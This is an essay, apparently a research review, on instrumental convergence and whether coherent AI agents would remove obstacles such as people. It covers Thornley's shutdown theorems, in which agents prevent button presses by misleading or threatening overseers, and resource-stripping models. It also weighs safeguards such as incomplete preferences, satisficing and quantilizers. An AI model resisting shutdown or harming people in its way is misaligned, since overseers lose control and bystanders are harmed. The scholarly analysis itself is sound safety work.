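
Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. He shows that a bias towards having more choices later need not be a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and that she faces the same choice again if she lives. The bias towards later choices makes her more likely to play. The published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

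Much of this apparent contradiction with Turner and colleagues comes from a difference in what the agent may care about. In the robot example, only the final state matters. Gallow lets Sia care about her own acts as well, so she might prefer calculating the digits of pi to stopping to turn people into raw material, even if stopping would help with the calculation later.

He doesn't think any of the three biases makes Sia likely to eliminate humanity. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, because agents create decisions for one another. An attack might also leave a lot to chance, since its outcome would depend on how people responded. And a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

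A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that even odds between any two complete plans are not enough for Gallow's argument. Nearly all of the best plans might still begin the same way, for example by improving technology and then using it for whatever the agent wants. Gallow replied that two biases conflict, because more plans begin that way but those plans also leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias was stronger. This is a large concession, since planning ahead is the main reason people expect agents to want resources.

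Tarsney's conclusion lies between those of Gallow and the defenders. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose greater power, meaning all the options it would otherwise have plus some extra ones. He also proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what such agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome does better in the first position, with an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, with 1/2 rather than 1/3, so neither position is simply more powerful than the other.

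This problem largely disappears for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer another position to absolute power, and would find almost absolute power nearly as attractive. If it had a good chance of gaining such power, it might accept large losses or risks to do so, unless its prospects were already very good without it. If future AI systems exist among many rivals of similar strength, where seizing power is dangerous and closes off other good options, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of rather little use in predicting how they will behave.

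### Which objections also hit the obstacle argument

Objections about how many goals favour power do not apply to the obstacle argument. The road agent demolishes the house because it values demolition at 99 and the detour at 97. The number of other possible agents that would do the same does not affect this choice, and neither does the way anyone counts the states. Clark defends his override argument against Gallow on similar grounds.

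That defence works only while the argument stays conditional. Anyone who uses the argument to predict what real AI systems will do has to say how likely such a system is to have a goal that gives people no weight. Thorstad's third criticism then applies in full, because the existence of many such goals doesn't show that training would easily produce one.

Another of Gallow's objections applies equally to both arguments. Being a billionaire might help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. Similarly, the road agent may benefit from the household being gone but still do better to build the detour, if demolition would use too many resources or might fail.

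A version of Thorstad's complaint about the degree of power also applies to the obstacle argument, because showing that an agent would remove one household doesn't show that it would remove humanity. Writers on power-seeking can explain why the harm would spread, since more power is nearly always useful. But a house in the way of a road is a local problem, so the obstacle argument leads to a catastrophe only if everyone is in the way, for instance because anyone might switch the agent off or build a rival to it. The agent would then be protecting its general ability to act, and the two arguments would converge.

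The difference also affects what would make an AI system safe. Carlsmith hopes that training might teach systems not to consider plans that involve seizing power, and Tarsney allows that an agent might have an aversion to seeking it. Neither would protect the household, because an agent with no desire for power could return its bulldozers at the end of every day and still demolish the house.

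## What coherence requires of an agent

Philosophers use "coherence" in at least two senses. An agent's ends and means are coherent if it intends to do what its ends require, and its preferences are coherent if they satisfy axioms such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Neither kind of coherence favours destroying an obstacle over going around it, but coherent preferences make it hard to design a useful agent that will let people switch it off.

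### Ends and means

Immanuel Kant held that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power, as far as reason governs what they do. By this standard, an agent is irrational if it intends to build a road and knows it needs cement, but does not intend to get any. If the agent could build the road only by demolishing a house, it would seem equally bound to demolish the house.

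Demolition is not a necessary means for the road agent, because the detour would also give it a road. Standard accounts cover only necessary means, as Brunero notes in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*. A newer theory by Sergio Tenenbaum also covers means that an agent could do without, but it requires only sufficient means. *Rational Powers in Action III* gives the example of someone listening to the radio who must stop at some point, though there is no exact last moment for doing so. If rationality required them always to take the option they most preferred, and they always most preferred to listen a little longer, they would never stop. Tenenbaum concludes that people pursuing vague ends may, and sometimes must, pass over the option they most prefer. "Build a good road reasonably soon" is a vague end, so an agent pursuing it might be allowed to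 build the detour even if it slightly preferred demolition.

Suppose the agent can't route the road around the house or buy the household out. John Broome and others defend a "wide-scope" reading of Kant's principle, which Way describes in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* as a requirement to "either intend the means, or else not intend the end". On this reading, an agent that gives up the road is as coherent as one that demolishes the house.

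Bad ends are one reason to read the principle this way. If having an end always gave people a reason to take the means, they could give themselves a reason to commit murder by deciding to. Rippon argues in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* that if only good ends gave people such reasons, we couldn't explain what is rational about a clever plan for a bad end. On the wide-scope reading, a murderer's intentions may be coherent, but they would be just as coherent if the murderer dropped the plan.

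Coherence doesn't require the agent to spare the household either. Some philosophers think that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that, if they are right, it might not be irrational for someone to refuse to act morally when acting morally wouldn't serve their ends.

The wide-scope reading also offers little protection if the agent can't give up its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses someone who can achieve an end only by killing a rival, and who can change neither the end nor the belief that killing is necessary. This person can be coherent only by intending to kill. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, then this person ought to intend to kill, which is hard to believe. Few people have an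 end they can't give up, but an engineer could presumably build a machine that did.

### Whether an agent may drop its goal

An agent that can give up its goal might still have a strong reason not to, since a goal is usually easier to achieve if someone keeps pursuing it. Bostrom says most agents will want to keep their present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

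In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she decides to abandon the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. They argue that she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time, because she was offered no cake while she had the goal.

A critic replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic thinks she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but declines to do something necessary to get one. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away the means to a present goal, but they make an exception when the means is the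 goal itself, because the failure will come only when the agent no longer has that goal. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it later counts as having failed.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument, at least for agents that care now about what happens later. But the original claim is narrower than it first appears. In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. He denies only that giving it up is irrational, and he allows that an AI system might keep its goals for other reasons.

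Expected utility theory supplies one such reason if the agent evaluates the future by its present preferences. The road agent values having no road at 0, so it will keep its goal as long as it values demolition at 99. An agent that evaluated each future moment by the preferences it would have at that moment might instead switch to a goal that was trivial to achieve. Writers who warn about ruthless agents nearly always have the first kind in mind. That kind of agent keeps its goal because it cares about there being a road in the future, and means-end coherence does not require it to care about that.

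### The road agent with a penalty

We can now make the road agent care a little about the household by giving it a 5-point penalty for demolishing the house with the people inside.

| Option | Value with no weight on the household | Value with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish the house with the people inside | 99 | 94 |
| Build a detour | 97 | 97 |
| Buy the household out | 95 | 95 |

The indifferent agent demolishes the house, and the other agent builds the detour. Both are coherent, since each can assign fixed numbers to outcomes and choose the action with the highest expected value. Both therefore satisfy all four axioms, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

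Taking a slower road when a faster one is available doesn't make the agent with the penalty exploitable. A money pump has to leave its victim worse off by the victim's own standards, as it did the university recruit who paid $60 to end up where she started. The agent that builds the detour gets the outcome it prefers. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they began, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted the trip.

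### The objection that any behaviour is coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that any behaviour is optimal under some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it performs and 0 to every other possible history. An observer who knows only that a machine maximises some utility function therefore can't predict that it will defend itself, gather resources or destroy obstacles.

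Shah criticises the argument that an intelligent system will be rational, that a rational system will maximise expected utility, and that a system maximising expected utility will kill everyone. He accepts that the argument works much better if it starts by assuming that the system cares about reasonably simple things in the world, and he thinks superintelligent systems probably would. However, this is an assumption about the system, and the axioms don't support it.

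Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, replied that coherence depends on more than outward behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in cars. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are parked, but the second will probably move once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, a twitching robot might have conflicting preferences. If it could notice the conflict and change itself, it would have a reason to resolve the conflict, and its behaviour would then change. Grace suspects that such changes would tend to make systems pursue outcomes more consistently, which would make them at least slightly more dangerous. She also notes that humans are still not very coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

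Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone has explained what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility. He compares utility to a video game character's health points. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would make little progress. He thinks psychological notions such as concepts, instincts and desires would explain more about an agent's goals than a utility function does.

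In their exchange, Shah and Grace found that they largely agreed. Pressure towards coherence could turn a system with weak, inconsistent goals into one that pursues its goals systematically, but it can't give goals to a system that has none. How strong that pressure would be is an empirical question.

The pressure toward coherence may not lead to it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency in how it treats oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

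Making an agent's preferences coherent could leave the people in its way either safer or in more danger. If an agent sometimes demolishes occupied houses and sometimes builds a detour, for no consistent reason, it can satisfy the axioms by caring either more or less about the residents.

### Agents that lean towards a goal

A system can also be useful without being fully coherent. Grace calls a machine a "pseudo-agent" if it tends to bring about some outcome but doesn't take every effective opportunity to do so. A thermostat is a very simple example. A better one might also open and close the windows, and a machine much closer to a maximiser might pay for research or build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. No physical system could do all the calculations that perfect maximisation requires, so every real agent falls short of it. Grace still considers humans close enough to maximisers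 to be alarming.

She thinks there may be many useful systems that are much less like maximisers than humans are. One could consist of a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that together tidy a house. It wouldn't look for new ways to keep the house tidy, and it wouldn't tend to make itself more coherent unless one of its rules happened to have that effect. A road-building machine of this type might have a rule that draws a curve around any occupied building. It would never consider demolition, so it would never calculate that demolition was worth 99.

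Companies would benefit somewhat from more agentic machines, which could find their own strategies. But if maximisers are as destructive as the argument about obstacles suggests, they are bad products, and customers should want something less extreme. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who forecasts markets and makes strategic plans but doesn't develop technology to manipulate everybody's brains.

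This is a real alternative to the coherent agent, but Grace admits that some harmful side effects fall on people other than the buyer, so the market may favour systems that are more agentic than is good for society. For example, a construction company's customers might be satisfied with a machine that was careless about someone else's house.

### Constraints as prices

People who object to demolishing an occupied house usually think that killing the household is wrong however good the road is, rather than treating the deaths as a 5-point disadvantage. A motive of this kind, which rules out or penalises an act whatever its results, is a constraint on action. Philosophers can recast such a rule as a ranking of outcomes by counting the act itself as part of the outcome, a method called "consequentializing". To represent a rule against killing, the ranking must give special weight to killings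 that the agent commits itself. An agent that simply wanted as few killings as possible would demolish one occupied house if this stopped a rival from demolishing two.

If the penalty is finite, the constraint works like a price. With the 5-point penalty, the agent would still demolish the house if the best alternative were worth less than 94. Risk has a similar effect. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether anyone is at home, and incurs the penalty only if someone dies. If p is the probability of a death, demolition is worth:

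99 − 5p

This is more than the detour's 97 whenever p is below 40%. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent would demolish the house only if p were below 0.2%, and with a penalty of a million, only if p were below two in a million. However large the penalty, the agent would accept some risk for a slightly faster road.

That isn't necessarily callous. Most people accept small risks to others when they drive to work, and an accident while building the detour might also kill someone. An agent with a large enough penalty could be more careful than any human engineer.

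A designer who wants an absolute rule could make the penalty infinite, but this violates the continuity axiom. The agent prefers an unobstructed road to the detour, and the detour to killing the household. Continuity requires it to prefer a gamble between the unobstructed road and the killing over the detour when the chance of the killing is small enough. With an infinite penalty, any chance of the killing, however small, makes the gamble worse than the detour.

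Assigning a value of minus infinity to killing someone also prevents the agent from ranking risky options. If the detour carries a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent will kill someone, its expected value is minus infinity, the same as that of demolishing the house with everyone inside. The agent could instead compare the chances of killing first and consider the road only when they are equal, but then it would give up any road, and spend any amount of money, to reduce a tiny risk very slightly.

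An agent could instead follow a threshold rule, such as one forbidding any act with more than a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out that what such a rule permits can depend on how the agent counts its acts. Suppose two apparently empty houses stand on the route, and each has an independent 0.6% chance of containing someone. The rule permits each demolition as a separate act but forbids the two as a single act, because together they have about a 1.2% chance of killing at least one person.

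None of this proves that an absolute constraint is irrational. Continuity is perhaps the easiest of the four axioms to give up. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims compelling money pumps for the other three axioms but not for continuity. Some researchers want AI systems to violate continuity. In the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), "non-Archimedean" describes utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. One of the paper's requirements is that blocking a shutdown should always be a dominated option for a machine when a person wants it to shut down.

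### Thornley's shutdown theorem

The strongest formal support for the argument about obstacles concerns a person who can switch the agent off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that an agent satisfying some seemingly innocuous conditions will often interfere with the button.

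In the basic situation, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case there is, say, a 50% chance that someone presses it. It can try to prevent this, which reduces the chance to 10%, or try to cause it, which raises the chance to 90%. The choice affects nothing else. Thornley's first theorem has six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence*: whether the agent prefers one option to another doesn't depend on what else is available.
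- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
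- *Transitivity*: the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Suppose the agent prefers to keep running. By the third and fourth conditions, it doesn't matter to the agent whether it is still running because it interfered or because nobody pressed the button anyway. The only difference between the three options that matters to it is therefore its chance of staying on, which is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 90% if it tries to prevent the pressing and 10% if it tries to cause the pressing. By Better Chances, the agent tries to prevent the pressing. An agent that preferred to be off would try to cause it.

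This result covers more agents than expected utility maximisers, since its conditions don't include completeness or continuity. An agent could avoid this conclusion if it had no preference between staying on and shutting down, and Thornley's second theorem addresses this possibility. He imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an outcome with early shutdown and an outcome with late shutdown. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on the other options available, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that could give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

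Interfering usually takes time or resources, but the third theorem shows why that often won't deter an agent. An agent that plans ahead should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If an idle day before shutdown makes no difference to it, this agent would rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than discover 50 today and then shut down. It would therefore give up 50 facts to keep the button unpressed for another day, and a more patient agent would give up more.

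Thornley's term "prevent" covers many kinds of behaviour, including hiding things from people, misleading them, threatening them and building a decoy button. The theorems give no reason to prefer killing the person to any of these. They show only that the person at the button is an obstacle and that the agent will act against that obstacle, which is not enough to support the argument about ruthless agents.

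### The condition that Thorstad disputes

Of the six conditions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is most like the assumption that the agent gives people no weight. An agent would violate this condition if it disliked interfering with the button the way the penalised road agent dislikes demolition.

Thornley considers training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but doubts this would be a reliable safeguard. Training could discourage only the forms of interference that engineers thought to test, and the agent might learn to avoid those specific acts without disliking interference in general. The dislike might also be too weak. Suppose staying on is worth 100 to the agent, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 90. If interference is certain to work but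 carries a penalty of 15, it is worth 85, so the agent leaves the button alone. If the agent later discovers a project that makes staying on worth 1,000, leaving the button alone is worth 900 and interfering is worth 985, so the agent interferes despite the same penalty.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley leaves out the most important part of the situation, that someone has asked the agent to shut down. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The dog has one preference in general and another given the request. In Thorstad's view, the theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything.

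A request to shut down could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that staying on would normally be worth 100 and shutting down 0, but that after an urgent request the agent believes there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −20,000 if it stays on. Staying on is now worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101, so the agent prefers to shut down. This can happen even if the agent satisfies Thornley's condition. Second, the agent might care about respecting people's wishes. It would then violate the condition, because it would prefer complying with a request to ignoring it even if everything else were the same.

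Thorstad accepts that neither effect would help much if the agent were badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but he says that defenders of the shutdown argument need to state and support that assumption. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, and that this is very different from causing a catastrophe after people have emphatically said not to. He adds that engineers would need to train a special dislike of button manipulation only if the agent were already inclined to ignore such warnings.

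The objection shows that the theorem shouldn't be read as a prediction about AI systems in general. It offers much less reassurance about an agent that is indifferent to people. Such an agent may not count a catastrophe for humanity as a bad outcome, in which case a warning about one gives it no reason to stop. The argument therefore still depends on whether the agent's goal gives people any weight.

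### Incomplete preferences

Thornley has looked for a way around his own theorems in agents that violate completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or find them equally good. An agent that does neither has a "preferential gap" between the options. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If this person found them equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap.

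Many writers on AI have claimed that theorems show advanced systems will maximise expected utility, because an agent that doesn't will end up with something worse than it could have had. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows only which preferences an observer can represent with a utility function. It doesn't show that an agent with other preferences will lose money or be exploited.

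Money pumps are the main remaining argument for completeness. Suppose the person trades the egg plus a dollar for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade gives them something they find worse than what they gave up, but they have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that their preferences don't force them to make the second trade. They can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so after giving up the egg plus a dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He argues that if their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades, this policy never requires them to act against a preference and protects them from every money pump of this type.

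Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, maintains that rationality requires completeness, but his arguments for the other three axioms assume it, so if completeness fails, those axioms lose their support too. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates the general claim more precisely, as the claim that any strategy other than maximising utility could be made strictly better, and proves that version false. In a 2025 paper that Thorstad cites, Adam Bales also denies that an agent that avoids exploitation must maximise expected utility.

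To solve the shutdown problem, Thornley proposes giving an agent preferences only between histories of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four if both histories ended early or both ended late, but it would have a gap between any short history and any long one. Adding one more fact to the long history wouldn't make the agent prefer it, just as adding the dollar didn't create a preference earlier. By the first theorem, the agent would then have no reason to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button.

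Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents along these lines. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they had and for choosing between shorter and longer games at random. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

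Thorstad objects that the training makes the agent pass up benefits. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game offers more coins. An ordinary agent would press the button to collect them, but the trained agent presses it only some of the time, and would do the same even if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. People will often want a machine to keep working because there is more good for it to do. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established.

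The same approach would not protect the household on the road's route. If demolition and the detour both leave the agent running for the same length of time, it can still value demolition at 99 and the detour at 97, in which case it will demolish the house unless somebody presses the button first. A designer could instead try to create a gap between the two options themselves, so that no gain in speed ever made up for a death. The agent would then prefer neither option, and its preferences would permit it to choose either one.

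## Goals that set no limit, and goals that do

A coherent agent could either demolish the house or build the detour, so its choice must depend on its goal. It matters how much weight the goal gives to other people and whether the agent ever has enough of what it wants.

### Indifference to a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to show why an agent that is indifferent to people often wouldn't leave them alone. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it puts on the regions' final states, and it follows the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

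Suppose people live in such a region, and the agent has a plan there that returns at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region. A plan that takes nothing from the region achieves less total value elsewhere, and the agent can't make up the difference inside the region because all of the region's states are worth the same.

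An agent that cares a little about the region may still take its resources. It will do so if they would raise its utility elsewhere by more than the state of the region could ever change it. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the resources and 103 with them. It will take them if the state of the region can change its utility by at most 2 points, but the theorem doesn't settle what it will do if the region can matter by up to 5.

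The agent also has no reason to take resources if taking them would use up more than it gains, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely to protect a place as rich in energy as the Earth.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "taking resources" covers any action that leaves the agent with more, even putting solar panels in an empty desert. The more alarming result, that the agent strips a region bare, comes from an example called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to change a digit in any region. It wants as many ones as possible, but it cares more about some regions than others. It burns all or all but one of the digits in a region it doesn't care about at all, provided there are enough zeros to change elsewhere.

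An agent that does care about the region isn't much better for the inhabitants. It turns the region's zeros into ones or burns them for energy, whatever the inhabitants want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent never leaves the region alone, but this follows partly from their choice of example, in which every agent wants ones. Their general model also allows an agent that likes the region best as it is, and that agent would leave the region alone if its preference were strong enough.

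The model assumes that the agent can find the best plan and knows what its actions will cause. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems would have to approximate, but they expect a powerful enough one to strip the region too if it could work out how. In their model, people who fight back are just a predictable part of the environment, so we can learn little from it about an agent that is unsure whether an attack would succeed. That was the decisive question in Clark's comparison of removal with compliance.

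### Objectives that leave something out

A designer can make a machine indifferent to something by leaving it out of the machine's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's warning about such omissions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. If the machine keeps increasing the value of its objective until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one didn't, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is included.

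The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 3, 6 and 7, in that order, for a total of 17. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement will eventually raise each of them to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero, so the total drops to about 14.1. At first the total may well rise, because revenue started so low, and designers who watched only the early results would then think the system was working.

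An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without disaster if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the losses can grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each further gain in an attribute matters less to people but uses at least as many resources as the last, and the benefit per unit of resources approaches zero.

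These results depend on the omitted attribute competing with the objective for resources. A household on the road's route is in danger because its house is on land the agent wants, but the same agent might never affect a household on the other side of the hill. The proofs also assume that the robot always prefers more of whatever its objective includes, so they don't cover a goal the robot could finish.

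### One million paperclips

Asking an AI for a fixed amount is a natural safeguard that might not work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI that wants, say, a million paperclips might still have no reason to stop once it had made them, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has made them, counted them, and is 99.99% sure that the number is right. If the number is wrong, a more thorough check would find and correct the error nine times out of ten, so checking would raise the agent's confidence to 99.999% and its expected utility by 0.00009. If it values nothing else, it has nothing to lose by checking, so it checks. It might then build better scanners, or more computers to work out whether its memories are false. Each round adds less expected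 utility than the last, but the gain never reaches zero.

Even a very small penalty in the agent's goal would break this pattern, since all future checks together are worth at most 0.0001 to it. The road agent's concern of 0.01 points per death, which was too weak to save a household of four, would be 0.0001 on the paperclip agent's scale of 0 to 1. That is enough to stop the paperclip agent from killing even one person for a check worth 0.00009. The agent might also hold back out of caution, because a war with humanity would not be worth the risk if it carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of someone melting down its paperclips.

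A time limit can also limit a goal. If the agent wants a million paperclips to exist at midnight tonight, nothing it does after midnight can affect its goal. Before midnight, it has as much reason as ever to clear obstacles. "As soon as possible" does not set such a limit. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk, but it might still spend the rest of time confirming that the milk had arrived.

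A designer could instead give the agent a stopping rule, such as "count twice, then shut down". The rule constrains the agent's actions, and it works only if the agent cares more about following it than about removing the little uncertainty that remains.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's goals would all have limits. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a person's desire for oxygen is easily satisfied, but if that person also always wants to improve the world further, their preferences as a whole can't be satisfied. Likewise, an AI with many goals would want the rest of the universe's resources if just one of those goals had no limit. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red might build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. A goal's limit might also be enormous, such as a whole galaxy.

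The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions whether extreme power or resources would serve an agent's goal better than moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply by distinguishing open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limit in space or time, from closed-ended ones such as "have fun tonight". They think extreme resources would help with many open-ended goals. They add that an agent able to do many things at once could pursue its most effective plan and also gather power, just as people drink water to stay healthy and also look after their health in other ways. This is a good reply for an agent with an open-ended goal and no reason to hold back, but it doesn't show that an agent with a closed-ended goal would want extreme resources.

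### Settling for good enough

Several designs try to limit how hard the agent pursues its goal instead of limiting the goal itself. The oldest is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s. A satisficing agent accepts any option whose expected utility passes some threshold. If the road agent's threshold is 90, then demolition at 99, the detour at 97 and buying the household out at 95 are all good enough. The rule doesn't choose between them, so what happens to the household depends on how the agent does, for example by taking the first acceptable plan it thinks of.

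Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raised a different objection. A maximiser would achieve at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite its own code to pass its threshold, since the maximiser would then work out the details.

In a commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, short of her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and could expect exactly 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

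Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she judges each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole plan in advance, she would plan to turn down the nine, although she would then be acting like a maximiser. Another commenter asked why a satisficer that was already above its threshold would bother to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would pass the threshold too. That is true, but it shows only that the satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it wants to, so the post's title overstates the conclusion. The possibility is still a safety concern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that a satisficer could meet its target by building another powerful agent to do the job.

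Some of the disagreement is about what satisficing means. An agent that is content with an expected nine paperclips would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. An agent that values each paperclip up to the ninth, and none after that, would reject the gamble and make nine. But the second agent is a maximiser with a limited goal, and it may go on counting its nine paperclips forever.

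### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design called a quantilizer. The institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a baseline, such as the range of things a human trader might do. It ranks the baseline actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, as defined in *When to use quantilization*.

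If q is 1%, each action in the top 1% becomes a hundred times as likely as it was in the baseline, and every other action becomes impossible. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. So for any kind of harm, including one that the designers never thought of:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the baseline

Suppose one in a million of the plans that human engineers might draw up for the road would kill the household. A quantilizer with q = 1% would choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000, even if its utility function gave no weight to the deaths. If a lethal plan had the highest utility, a maximiser choosing from the same plans would pick it every time.

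This guarantee is only as good as the baseline. If careless engineers would kill the household in one plan out of a hundred, the bound for q = 1% is 100%, which is no protection. Small risks also add up over thousands of decisions. And a designer who wants results far better than a human's has to make q very small, which weakens the bound. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust the baseline for rare harms. People may forget to penalise some failures, but they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

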